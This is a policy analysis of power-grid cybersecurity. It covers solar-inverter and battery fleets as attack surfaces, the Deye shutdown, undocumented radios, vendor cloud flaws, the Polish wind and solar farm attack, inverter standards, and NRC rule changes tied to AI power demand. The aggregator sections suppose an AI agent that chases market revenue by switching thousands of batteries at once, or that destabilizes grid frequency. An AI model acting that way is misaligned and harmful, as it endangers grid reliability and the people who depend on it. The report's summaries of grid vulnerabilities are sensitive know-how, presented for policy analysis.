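### How many inverters equal a power plant

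A single power plant gets a medium-impact rating at 1,500 megawatts, the combined capacity of 187,500 home inverters of 8 kilowatts each. The United States had passed 5 million solar installations by 2024, 97% of them residential, so that many inverters would be about 4% of the country's home systems.

Large grids are planned to survive bigger sudden losses than that. According to Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, the state's grid must withstand a sudden loss of 2,750 megawatts without its frequency falling below 59.3 hertz. Continental Europe's grid is designed for a "reference incident" of 3,000 megawatts.

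| Loss of generation | Megawatts | 8-kilowatt inverters at full output |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a medium-impact plant | 1,500 | 187,500 |
| Planned limit, Texas | 2,750 | 343,750 |
| Planned limit, continental Europe | 3,000 | 375,000 |
| Estimated loss that would force disconnection of customers in Europe | 4,500 | 562,500 |

The last figure comes from academic research that Forescout cites, along with a similar estimate of 536,000 inverters. An expert quoted by DW gave a higher threshold for major disruption in Europe, about 10,000 megawatts. These estimates depend on how much reserve is available and what other problems the grid has at the time.

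The inverter counts are also too low for most hours, since solar panels reach full output only around midday in clear weather. At half output, an attacker would need twice as many inverters. An attacker using batteries would need fewer devices, because an 8-kilowatt battery that switches from charging to discharging changes the balance of supply and demand by 16 kilowatts. Fewer than 94,000 of them could shift the grid by 1,500 megawatts at night.

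Far fewer devices could cause trouble locally. For *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026), Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues searched internet scan data for solar equipment that anyone could reach without going through a maker's cloud. They found 66,379 devices in more than 150 countries, at least 11,826 of which had known vulnerabilities. They then modeled the grid on the Hawaiian island of Oahu with its 571 exposed and vulnerable systems, which could together produce 41.1 megawatts.

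The average system was about 72 kilowatts, so many of them probably belonged to businesses. In the simulation, an attacker who controlled all of them could push the voltage more than 10% below normal at 18 of the grid's 37 connection points and overload 6 of its 89 lines. The attacker needed so little power partly because inverters can manipulate reactive power as well as output. The simulation tested a worst case on a synthetic grid, and the researchers inferred what an attacker could do from public documents and scans of the devices. It is good evidence that a small grid is vulnerable, but it does not show that anyone could carry out the full attack.

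### The inverters that stopped working in November 2024

In November 2024, some solar inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed an error message. Deye, a Chinese manufacturer that also supplies hardware and software to the American brand Sol-Ark, made them. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* described the allegation that Deye had shut them down remotely, and reported that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working.

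Deye denied this. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that a few inverters, all in the United States, had shown a pop-up message, and that nobody had controlled them remotely. Deye said its devices regularly check whether they are authorized for the place where they operate. The check failed, it said, because these models lacked the UL certification that its contracts with distributors required for the American market. Sol-Ark said the affected inverters were Deye-branded units that others had sold without authorization.

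Nobody has publicly established whether a person at Deye ordered the shutdown or how many homes lost their inverters. Even by Deye's account, the company had built in a mechanism that decided whether a customer's device was authorized without asking the customer or the local utility. An error in such a check could also affect legitimate equipment. Almost two years after the shutdown, the FCC (2026) published a national security finding with a warning that remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters".

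### Undocumented radios

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. It also reported that cellular radios had been found in some batteries. The version of the story that TechCentral carried relied on two unnamed people and did not give the number of devices examined. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo". US officials later warned of undocumented radios in inverters and battery systems used along highways, according to TechRadar's *US solar highway infrastructure may contain hidden malicious tech, officials warn*.

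The Department of Energy's laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reports that two had communications that did not match their documents, and that the department judged both cases unintentional and not malicious. Such mismatches can occur because documents often list only the features a manufacturer has activated. Groom reported for Reuters that the department shared its analysis with companies in the industry but did not publish it. A separate alarm in Denmark turned out to concern other energy equipment, not solar inverters.

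The inspection weakens the allegation but does not rule it out. If a laboratory picks 30 inverters at random and finds no malicious radio, it can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of all inverters contain one. The finding also does not establish what was in the batteries. Investigators have shown that some products contain undocumented communication features, but the claim that someone put them there for sabotage remains an allegation.

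A saboteur at the manufacturer would seldom need a hidden radio, because the inverters' ordinary internet connection already carries commands. A secret channel would be useful mainly at large sites where the owner has put the inverters behind a firewall.

### Weaknesses in the makers' cloud services

Forescout studied six of the largest inverter makers and reported 46 new vulnerabilities in the products and cloud services of three: Sungrow and Growatt from China, and SMA from Germany. An attacker could take over Growatt customers' accounts and then switch their inverters on or off. Attacking Sungrow's equipment took more steps but let an attacker run code on the communication module. The SMA flaw could have let an attacker run code on the company's web portal. Forescout found nothing serious at Huawei, Ginlong Solis or GoodWe, but it had spent limited time on each company and cautioned against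 ranking them by the results.

The researchers showed that the flaws existed and described how an attacker could use some of them to control inverters. Forescout described as a hypothesis the idea that an attacker could have assembled a large enough fleet to destabilize a grid. Flaws in a cloud portal do not automatically give full control of the devices connected to it. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* found vulnerabilities in platforms from Deye and Solarman that manage solar plants with about 195 gigawatts of capacity, but that total is an upper limit on what an intruder might reach.

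Forescout also described an attack that would repeatedly raise and lower the inverters' output against the grid's own corrections, widening the frequency swing each time. The company did not test this on a real grid. An AI agent that had learned a poor response to frequency could in principle do the same by accident, since inverters react within a fraction of a second.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

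On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, contains the most detailed evidence of the four cases. At every site, the attackers got in through a combined firewall and remote-access device that accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication. Many controllers inside still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. The pattern suggested that at least part of the work was automated.

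The local grid companies lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers' level of access also put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. Raymaker and colleagues cite an estimate that a broader attack could have removed more than 1,000 megawatts.

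The same attackers tried to destroy data at a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers, but security software stopped them. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had targeted a second such plant through a private mobile network.

The attackers targeted commercial farms, not homes, and disabled the controllers that link the farms to the grid companies instead of commanding the inverters. The case is still relevant to the American rules because similar farms in the United States could easily fall below 75 megavolt-amperes and therefore outside the CIP standards. The Hitachi controllers at most of the sites also had a weakness that matters for any device with remote updates. Newer firmware could check that an update was genuine, but only if the owner switched the feature on, and none had.

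### Device standards and state rules

IEEE 1547 is the main American technical standard for connecting distributed energy resources. It specifies how an inverter must respond to abnormal voltage or frequency, including staying connected through brief disturbances, and requires an interface through which others can read and change the inverter's settings. States and utilities make the standard binding by including it in their connection rules. It leaves most cybersecurity requirements to others. An inverter that meets the standard will still carry out a harmful command that arrives through an approved channel.

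UL 2941, published in 2023, tests the device's security, including access control and software updates. A product that passed would be harder to attack in the way the Polish controllers were, but certification is voluntary unless a state, utility or buyer requires it. A secure inverter also gives no protection against an intruder who sends commands from the manufacturer's own cloud service. *Cybersecurity for Smart Inverters* (McCarthy, Marron and colleagues, 2024), drafted for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains guidelines for homes and small businesses, which are also voluntary.

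States have the clearest authority to make such standards compulsory. California's connection rules have required inverters with grid-support functions since 2017. In 2024, the national association of state utility commissioners and the Department of Energy published security baselines for distribution companies and the resources connected to them, which states may adopt or ignore. If a large state required UL 2941 for every new inverter, manufacturers would probably build to that standard nationwide. The millions of inverters already installed would be harder to fix.

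### Restrictions on foreign suppliers and remote access

In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced inverters to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models on the list cannot get the authorization they need for the American market. In August, the agency narrowed the entry to inverters that can work in parallel with the grid and have, or can accept, a component for remote communication (FCC, 2026). It also exempted products that qualify for a domestic manufacturing tax credit, and the Departments of War and Homeland Security can approve others. Makers may keep sending certain software updates to previously authorized devices until January 1, 2029, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026).

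The update waiver is sensible, because cutting off security patches would make installed inverters less safe. But it also lets foreign makers keep their access to inverters in existing homes. The FCC's list also does not limit what an American company may do with an American inverter.

Lithuania prohibits manufacturers from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely accessing the management systems of solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kilowatts. The restrictions began in May 2025 and have applied to existing plants since May 2026, so some owners have had to retrofit their equipment, according to the IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). They deal with installed equipment far better than the American list does, but the size threshold excludes home systems.

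The European Union has begun to withhold funding from projects that use inverters from high-risk countries, which the IEA expects to affect mainly large projects. The funding limits do not affect the Chinese-made inverters already on Europe's grid, whose capacity Reuters put at more than 200 gigawatts, over 60 times the reference incident. The IEA estimates that choosing a supplier from outside the high-risk countries adds just under 2% to the cost of a large solar project, but about 20% for homes that use the most expensive types of inverter.

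Restricting equipment by country of origin would not have stopped the attack in Poland, because the damaged controllers came from Hitachi and the Polish company Mikronika. The problem was factory passwords and weak remote access. *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters*, by the law firm CMS, gives better advice. It recommends that project owners consider who controls remote access, cloud monitoring and firmware updates, as well as the equipment brand.

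The EU's network code on cybersecurity, a binding regulation adopted in 2024, comes closest to covering aggregators. It applies to electricity companies whose compromise could seriously disrupt cross-border power flows, and under European law a company that does aggregation counts as an electricity company. Authorities decide which companies qualify by assessing the potential impact, so an aggregator could be covered even if it owns no power plants. The code is taking effect in stages, and whether it covers many aggregators will depend on where authorities set the thresholds. NERC has no comparable way to classify a company by the home devices it controls.

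### Could an aggregator hand dispatch to an AI agent?

No federal reliability standard would stop an American aggregator from giving an AI agent full authority to charge and discharge 300,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, or 1,500 megawatts in total. A company that controlled the same capacity in large solar farms from one room would have a medium-impact control center and the CIP duties that follow, but the aggregator would have none of those duties. It could run the agent in a public cloud and retrain it every night. It could also leave the control room empty, because NERC's requirement for certified operators would not apply to it. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector, and noted that smaller utilities had adopted cloud technology quickly, partly because regulators watch them less closely.

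Section 215 of the Federal Power Act covers "users" of the bulk power system as well as its owners and operators, so NERC might argue that a very large aggregator is a user. But NERC would first have to create a suitable registration category and get FERC to approve it.

Home systems and aggregators do face other limits. Each inverter has an output rating and protective settings, and the agreement with the local utility may cap how much power a house sends out. Market operators charge aggregators that fail to deliver what they sold. Contracts with homeowners may reserve part of each battery for outages, and a manufacturer can cut off an aggregator that misuses its cloud service. These limits protect individual homes, the local grid or the parties to a contract, but none of them caps how much power one company may switch at the same moment.

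Small devices have an advantage over a large plant because unrelated failures average out. If 1% of 20,000 batteries ignore a command, the aggregator loses about 200 of them, or 1 megawatt, and can plan for it. But a wrong decision by the agent would reach all 20,000, much as a shared software fault reaches every channel of a reactor trip system. Even a decision that doesn't look wrong could cause trouble. An agent rewarded for market revenue could learn to switch every battery from charging to discharging the second the price rises, which for the 1,500-megawatt aggregator would be a sudden change of 3,000 megawatts. Ordinary price-following software can do this too, but an agent that changes its strategy overnight would be harder for grid operators to anticipate.

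A simple limit in the inverters would reduce the danger whichever program controlled them. If each battery waited a random time of up to ten minutes before acting on a large change, those 3,000 megawatts would arrive at about 5 megawatts a second, giving power plants time to adjust. The delay would have to be in firmware that the aggregator could not change, and someone would have to protect that firmware from the maker's own mistakes. The delay would also rule out some useful services, such as steadying the grid's frequency within a second, which aggregators can earn money by offering. Regulators could exempt a fixed number of megawatts for that purpose. States could require the delay in their connection rules, and FERC could have market operators make it a condition of taking part in their markets.

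## Data-center power demand and the push to loosen the rules

AI data centers use electricity around the clock, and their owners now buy it directly from nuclear plants. The Trump administration cites this demand among its reasons for rewriting the NRC's rules. Parts of the rewrite would change how companies prove that software is fit for a reactor, though the nuclear industry had sought some of those changes long before AI used so much power.

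### How much power, and from which reactors

The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, as Asianet Newsable summarized it, projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so the increase equals the annual output of about 65 such reactors. Developers can finish few new reactors by 2030, so other sources will have to supply most of the increase.

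Technology companies have signed contracts for power from both old and new nuclear plants. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy about 835 megawatts for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island once Constellation restarts it. Google has arranged to buy about 500 megawatts from small reactors that the developer Kairos Power plans to build. Meta's nuclear plans total 6.6 gigawatts, according to Fierce Network. They include power from Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that the Slammer worm reached in 2003, and from future reactors by Oklo, whose first application the NRC denied in 2022.

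The owner of an old plant with a long contract has a reason to replace worn-out controls, because it wants to keep the plant running for decades with few unplanned shutdowns. A developer of new reactors mostly wants a quick license.

### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14300* (White House, 2025) on May 23, 2025. Its opening paragraph lists AI, quantum computing and traditional manufacturing among the industries that nuclear energy could power. It also presents nuclear energy as a way to end dependence on geopolitical rivals.

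The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Executive Order 14300) requires the NRC to revise all its regulations and guidance, working with the White House budget office and a team from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting program. Proposed rules were due within nine months and final rules within 18, by November 23, 2026. The order also requires the NRC to cut staff and to decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor. The NRC took 39 months to approve just the digital protection system at the Limerick nuclear plant.

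In March 2026, NRC officials expected to meet the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). They proposed nearly all the rules by September but finished only some of them on time.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Possible effect on plant software |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53, for new plants | In force since April | Reactors may follow outside power requests within limits |
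| Use of Energy and War Department reactor data | Final rule issued in October | Applicants may cite earlier tests of a design |
| Contested license hearings | Final rule issued in October | Opponents have less time to challenge a digital system |
| Advisory committee reviews | Direct final rule, open for comment until December 17 | Fewer independent reviews of familiar technology |
| July package | Proposed | Changes to quality assurance, plant changes and analysis methods |
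| Security package | Proposed, with a final rule planned for January 2027 | Fewer cyber controls in the NRC's guide |
| September package | Proposed | More flexible control-room staffing |
| Part 57, for low-risk reactors | Proposed | Remote or autonomous operation |

Part 53 was under way before the order, and Congress had called for such a framework in 2019. A direct final rule takes effect without a separate proposal unless the agency receives significant objections. The NRC expects to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reported. The agency skipped public comment on the first rule it issued under the order, a set of procedural changes in late 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025).

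### What the July 2026 package would change for software

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed 17 measures in a 553-page rule (docket NRC-2025-0975), according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Most concern construction, siting, emergency planning, fuel and license renewal. None is specific to AI, and none would repeal the policy on shared software faults. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

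Companies have followed the quality-assurance criteria in Appendix B since 1970. The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, repeats the complaint that Appendix B does not explicitly address software, so applicants rely on guidance that they interpret differently. The NRC would add a voluntary alternative, Appendix T, based on an international standard for nuclear suppliers. A company that chose it would have to document and control software throughout its life if the software performs a safety function or engineers use it to analyze or verify the design of plant equipment. An AI program that checked pump designs would need these controls even if nobody installed it in the plant.

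Only copies of a reactor that has already been built and operated could use Appendix T, and they could not depart from the first plant's design. If the first plant had a trained model in its controls, the copies would have it too. The NRC might also stop inspecting the suppliers, since it would have examined their work the first time. This would save effort if the original review was sound, but every copy would repeat any flaw that reviewers missed in the first plant's model.

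The package would also change 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that determines which plant changes need prior NRC approval. To meet the first two of the rule's eight criteria, a company could use its probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change makes accidents and equipment malfunctions at most minimally more likely. The NRC must already have accepted the risk model for an earlier use, and the model must cover the whole change. The change must also preserve defense in depth and safety margins. The other six criteria would remain in place.

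This would help software upgrades less than it first appears. In the earlier example of two cooling trains with the same new controller, the company might assume that the program always fails, calculate that the plant's risk barely rises, and satisfy the second criterion without knowing the program's failure rate. But it would still have to deal with the sixth criterion, which decided that case. The separate November draft on digital upgrades, which Headwaters Wire described, matters more for software upgrades.

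A separate provision would revise the eighth criterion, which covers the calculations in a plant's safety analysis. A company that changes a calculation method now needs a license amendment unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Under the proposal, the NRC could instead approve the company's program for verifying and validating its models and measuring their uncertainty. The company could then change methods within that program on its own. The program would have to be tailored to each kind of calculation, so approval for one kind would not apply to another.

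This could matter more for AI than anything else in the package, although it concerns analysis, not control. A reactor developer could train a fast model to imitate a slow physics simulation, then retrain it on operating data without a new NRC review each time. The NRC would approve a way of changing the model. No current nuclear rule clearly allows that for software that runs equipment. As with the AI monitor in the RegLab exercise, an error in the model could use up a plant's safety margin.

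Two other provisions would make it easier to propose alternatives. Today, a company that wants to replace a fixed numerical limit often needs an exemption. The NRC would let it propose a criterion based on risk or performance instead, and would keep a record of approved alternatives that others could reuse. The proposal would also state explicitly that an applicant can justify a departure from the General Design Criteria within its application, though the NRC says this would not change how it reviews the justification. A company that wanted to omit a diverse backup for a neural network would therefore have less paperwork, but it would still have to meet the same burden of proof.

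A new definition of "safety-related" could have wider effects. Equipment is safety-related if a plant relies on it for certain purposes in design basis events, and the NRC would now consider the estimated frequency of an initiating failure when deciding which events count. Equipment needed only for an event that was excluded as too rare could lose its safety-related status, along with the strictest software requirements. An AI controller might then qualify for a function that today requires safety-related equipment, even if the evidence about the AI had not improved. New applicants would have to use the definition, while existing plants could choose to.

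### Reactor data from the Energy and War Departments

On October 22, 2026, after receiving 136 comments on its proposal, the NRC finished the first major reactor rule under the order. A company may now cite a design's earlier authorization by the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence that its safety features work. The NRC will still evaluate commercial projects independently, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The order had called for a narrower review, covering only the new risks of commercial use and not those the departments had already addressed.

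The two departments can authorize their own reactors without an NRC license, under their own safety requirements. The NRC's policy on shared software faults guides NRC reviewers and does not bind either department. A department could apply an equally strict standard, but an applicant cannot assume that it did. The NRC's final rule requires applicants to identify how the earlier authorization satisfies NRC regulations and to address any changes in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

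A demonstration may provide little evidence that control software is reliable. If a demonstration reactor runs for a full year without a control fault, the company can say with 95% confidence only that such faults occur fewer than about three times a year. If the reactor never had an emergency during that year, the company learns even less about how the software would respond to one. The record would be more useful for physical behavior such as heat removal, which engineers can measure and compare with their calculations.

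The rule could cause a problem if NRC reviewers, under pressure to meet the 18-month limit, treated the authorization as settling questions about the software, though the text does not require them to. An applicant with a learned controller would be wise to do the NRC's analysis of shared software faults anyway, because the earlier authorization might not include one.

### Did AI's demand for power cause the changes?

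AI's power demand explains the speed of the changes better than their content. The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote in July 2025 that it had sought major reform of the NRC "for over a decade". In 2022 the institute pressed for a looser policy on shared software faults, and the NRC revised the policy in May 2023, two years before the order.

Other ideas in the July package are even older. When the NRC last rewrote 50.59, in 1999, it recognized that companies might one day use risk assessments in these reviews. NRC staff had observed in 1997 that growing computing power would make new methods of analysis more accurate.

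The institute's 2025 proposals on digital controls went beyond the 2023 revision. The institute wanted the NRC to drop its policy on shared software faults and stop assuming in its reviews that such a fault exists. It also asked the NRC to remove IEEE 603, the engineering standard for safety systems, from its regulations. It justified these requests by the age of existing equipment, not by the needs of data centers. The NRC has granted only part of what the institute asked for. The November draft would remove the exclusion for protection systems, but the 2023 policy and IEEE 603 remain. Companies can already propose alternatives to IEEE 603.

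The order changed the NRC's priorities. In the July proposal, the NRC wrote that some of the changes "had not been advanced as regulatory priorities" and that the order "catalyzed" its work. The order also set the 18-month deadlines. It names AI, but only as one of several reasons, and an official statement of purpose is limited evidence of motive.

The NRC would probably have relaxed some of its rules on digital equipment even without AI's demand for power, because it had been doing so since 2018. It might have taken longer and allowed more time for comment. The effort to rewrite nearly every rule in 18 months is much harder to explain without political pressure to build reactors, and AI is a large part of the case for building them now.

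### The case for replacing old equipment

The industry's best argument for looser rules is the need to replace aging equipment, which has little to do with AI. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, existing protection and control systems are becoming obsolete and have more random failures as they age. Digital equipment can diagnose its own faults and give engineers more data. The institute says the NRC slows modernization by assuming that digital systems contain shared faults, which forces companies to seek license amendments.

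Duke's trouble finding spare parts for Oconee supports the claim that replacement is sometimes necessary, although the obsolete equipment there was digital. Limerick's long review and $167 million cost help explain why few companies have tried a complete replacement. But a new protection system would be expensive to design, install and test even without regulatory review, so the NRC's rules were not the only obstacle.

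Random failures also reduce a protection system's reliability less than the argument implies. In the earlier four-channel example, each channel failed on 1 demand in 1,000. If aging raised that rate to 1 in 100 and the failures stayed independent, the whole trip system would fail on about 4 demands in a million, still fewer than the 10 in a million calculated for new channels with a 1% share of common-cause failures. Independent failures mainly cost the owner repairs, spare parts and unnecessary shutdowns.

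The comparison changes if parts of the same age and type begin to fail together, because voting between channels then helps much less. An owner who can show this has a strong safety case for replacement. Self-diagnosis is also an advantage, though engineers have to design it carefully. At Turkey Point, the self-test kept the sequencers from responding.

### Budget cuts and independent review

The administration has proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminating nearly 200 positions, according to Saunders's op-ed in Fierce Network. Saunders quotes the administration's view that the agency's "outdated and overly risk-averse" approach holds back the reactors that energy-intensive industries need. The NRC spends less than $1 billion a year and recovers more than 80% of its operating budget from license fees. An 8% cut would therefore be less than $80 million, and taxpayers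 would save at most about $16 million.

Saunders concludes that the administration wants to weaken the NRC's ability to challenge new reactors. The small savings are consistent with that view but do not prove it, because the administration has cut staff at many agencies. The effect on the NRC's capacity is easier to predict. The July package would replace some standard reviews with judgments about risk models, validation programs and alternative criteria. Those judgments require experienced reviewers, and reviewing a trained controller would also require people who understand machine learning. If the NRC loses such people, applicants may wait longer, or reviewers may accept arguments they lack the time to test.

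In a statement about its first year under the order, the NRC said that "rigorous safety regulation and rapid innovation can, and must, go together."

The NRC also intends to use the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards less often. Under the November rule, the committee would focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology and other safety-significant issues. Gayed (2026) counted 85 license renewals that would no longer need the committee's review, in the investment newsletter *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

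A reactor controlled by a neural network should still count as novel, but a conventional digital protection system might not, particularly after Oconee and Limerick. The committee's 2022 advice on software failures and manual backups concerned conventional digital systems, so the Commission would lose some advice of this kind if it stopped referring those systems to the committee.

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) now reviews NRC rules before the NRC proposes them and again before it issues them, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). This lets the White House influence a technical rule before the public sees it. Comment periods between the two reviews average 30 days. OIRA's review can be slow, and a final rule on credit ratings had been there for 358 days by September 1.

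Even some supporters of nuclear power want the NRC to be more open. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Greenwald, president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, said that many of the proposals would make licensing more efficient. But Greenwald also asked for guardrails and wanted the NRC to publish its staff's submissions to the commissioners and the commissioners' votes. The NRC published each commissioner's vote when it rejected the industry's cyber security petition in 2021. If it now relaxes a software requirement, publishing the staff's submissions as well would let outsiders see whether its own engineers had agreed.

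### Large loads and stricter rules on the grid

The rules for grid software are mostly becoming stricter. FERC has approved requirements for network monitoring inside control centers and stronger protection for low-impact sites, and NERC has begun registering smaller solar and wind plants. The FCC has restricted foreign inverters. Regulators adopted these measures because of intrusions, supply-chain risks and equipment that performed poorly during grid disturbances, not because data centers needed more power. The cloud standards that NERC is drafting would give utilities more freedom, but data-center demand did not prompt them either.

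Data centers raise a separate problem because they can disconnect suddenly. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused a series of voltage dips, and control logic inside nearby data centers switched them to their own backup power. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators had to reduce generation to compensate. A generating plant of that size would have a medium-impact rating under the CIP standards, but data centers, as customers, did not have to register with NERC.

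In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider a rule on connecting loads above 20 megawatts directly to the transmission network. The department suggested faster studies for large customers that agree to reduce their demand when the grid needs it. Two months later FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centers beside power plants. These measures dealt with connections, studies and costs, and neither relaxed the CIP standards or the requirement for certified operators.

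They could still lead to more automatic control. A data center that promises to cut its demand by 500 megawatts at short notice will probably use software to choose which computing jobs to stop. If NERC has not registered the owner, the owner could let an AI agent make that choice and decide when the load returns, with no duty under the CIP standards to protect the agent or document its updates. The utility could use its connection agreement to limit how fast the load changes. It would need to enforce that limit with equipment the agent cannot alter, because 500 megawatts returning in one step could strain the grid that the cut was meant to help.
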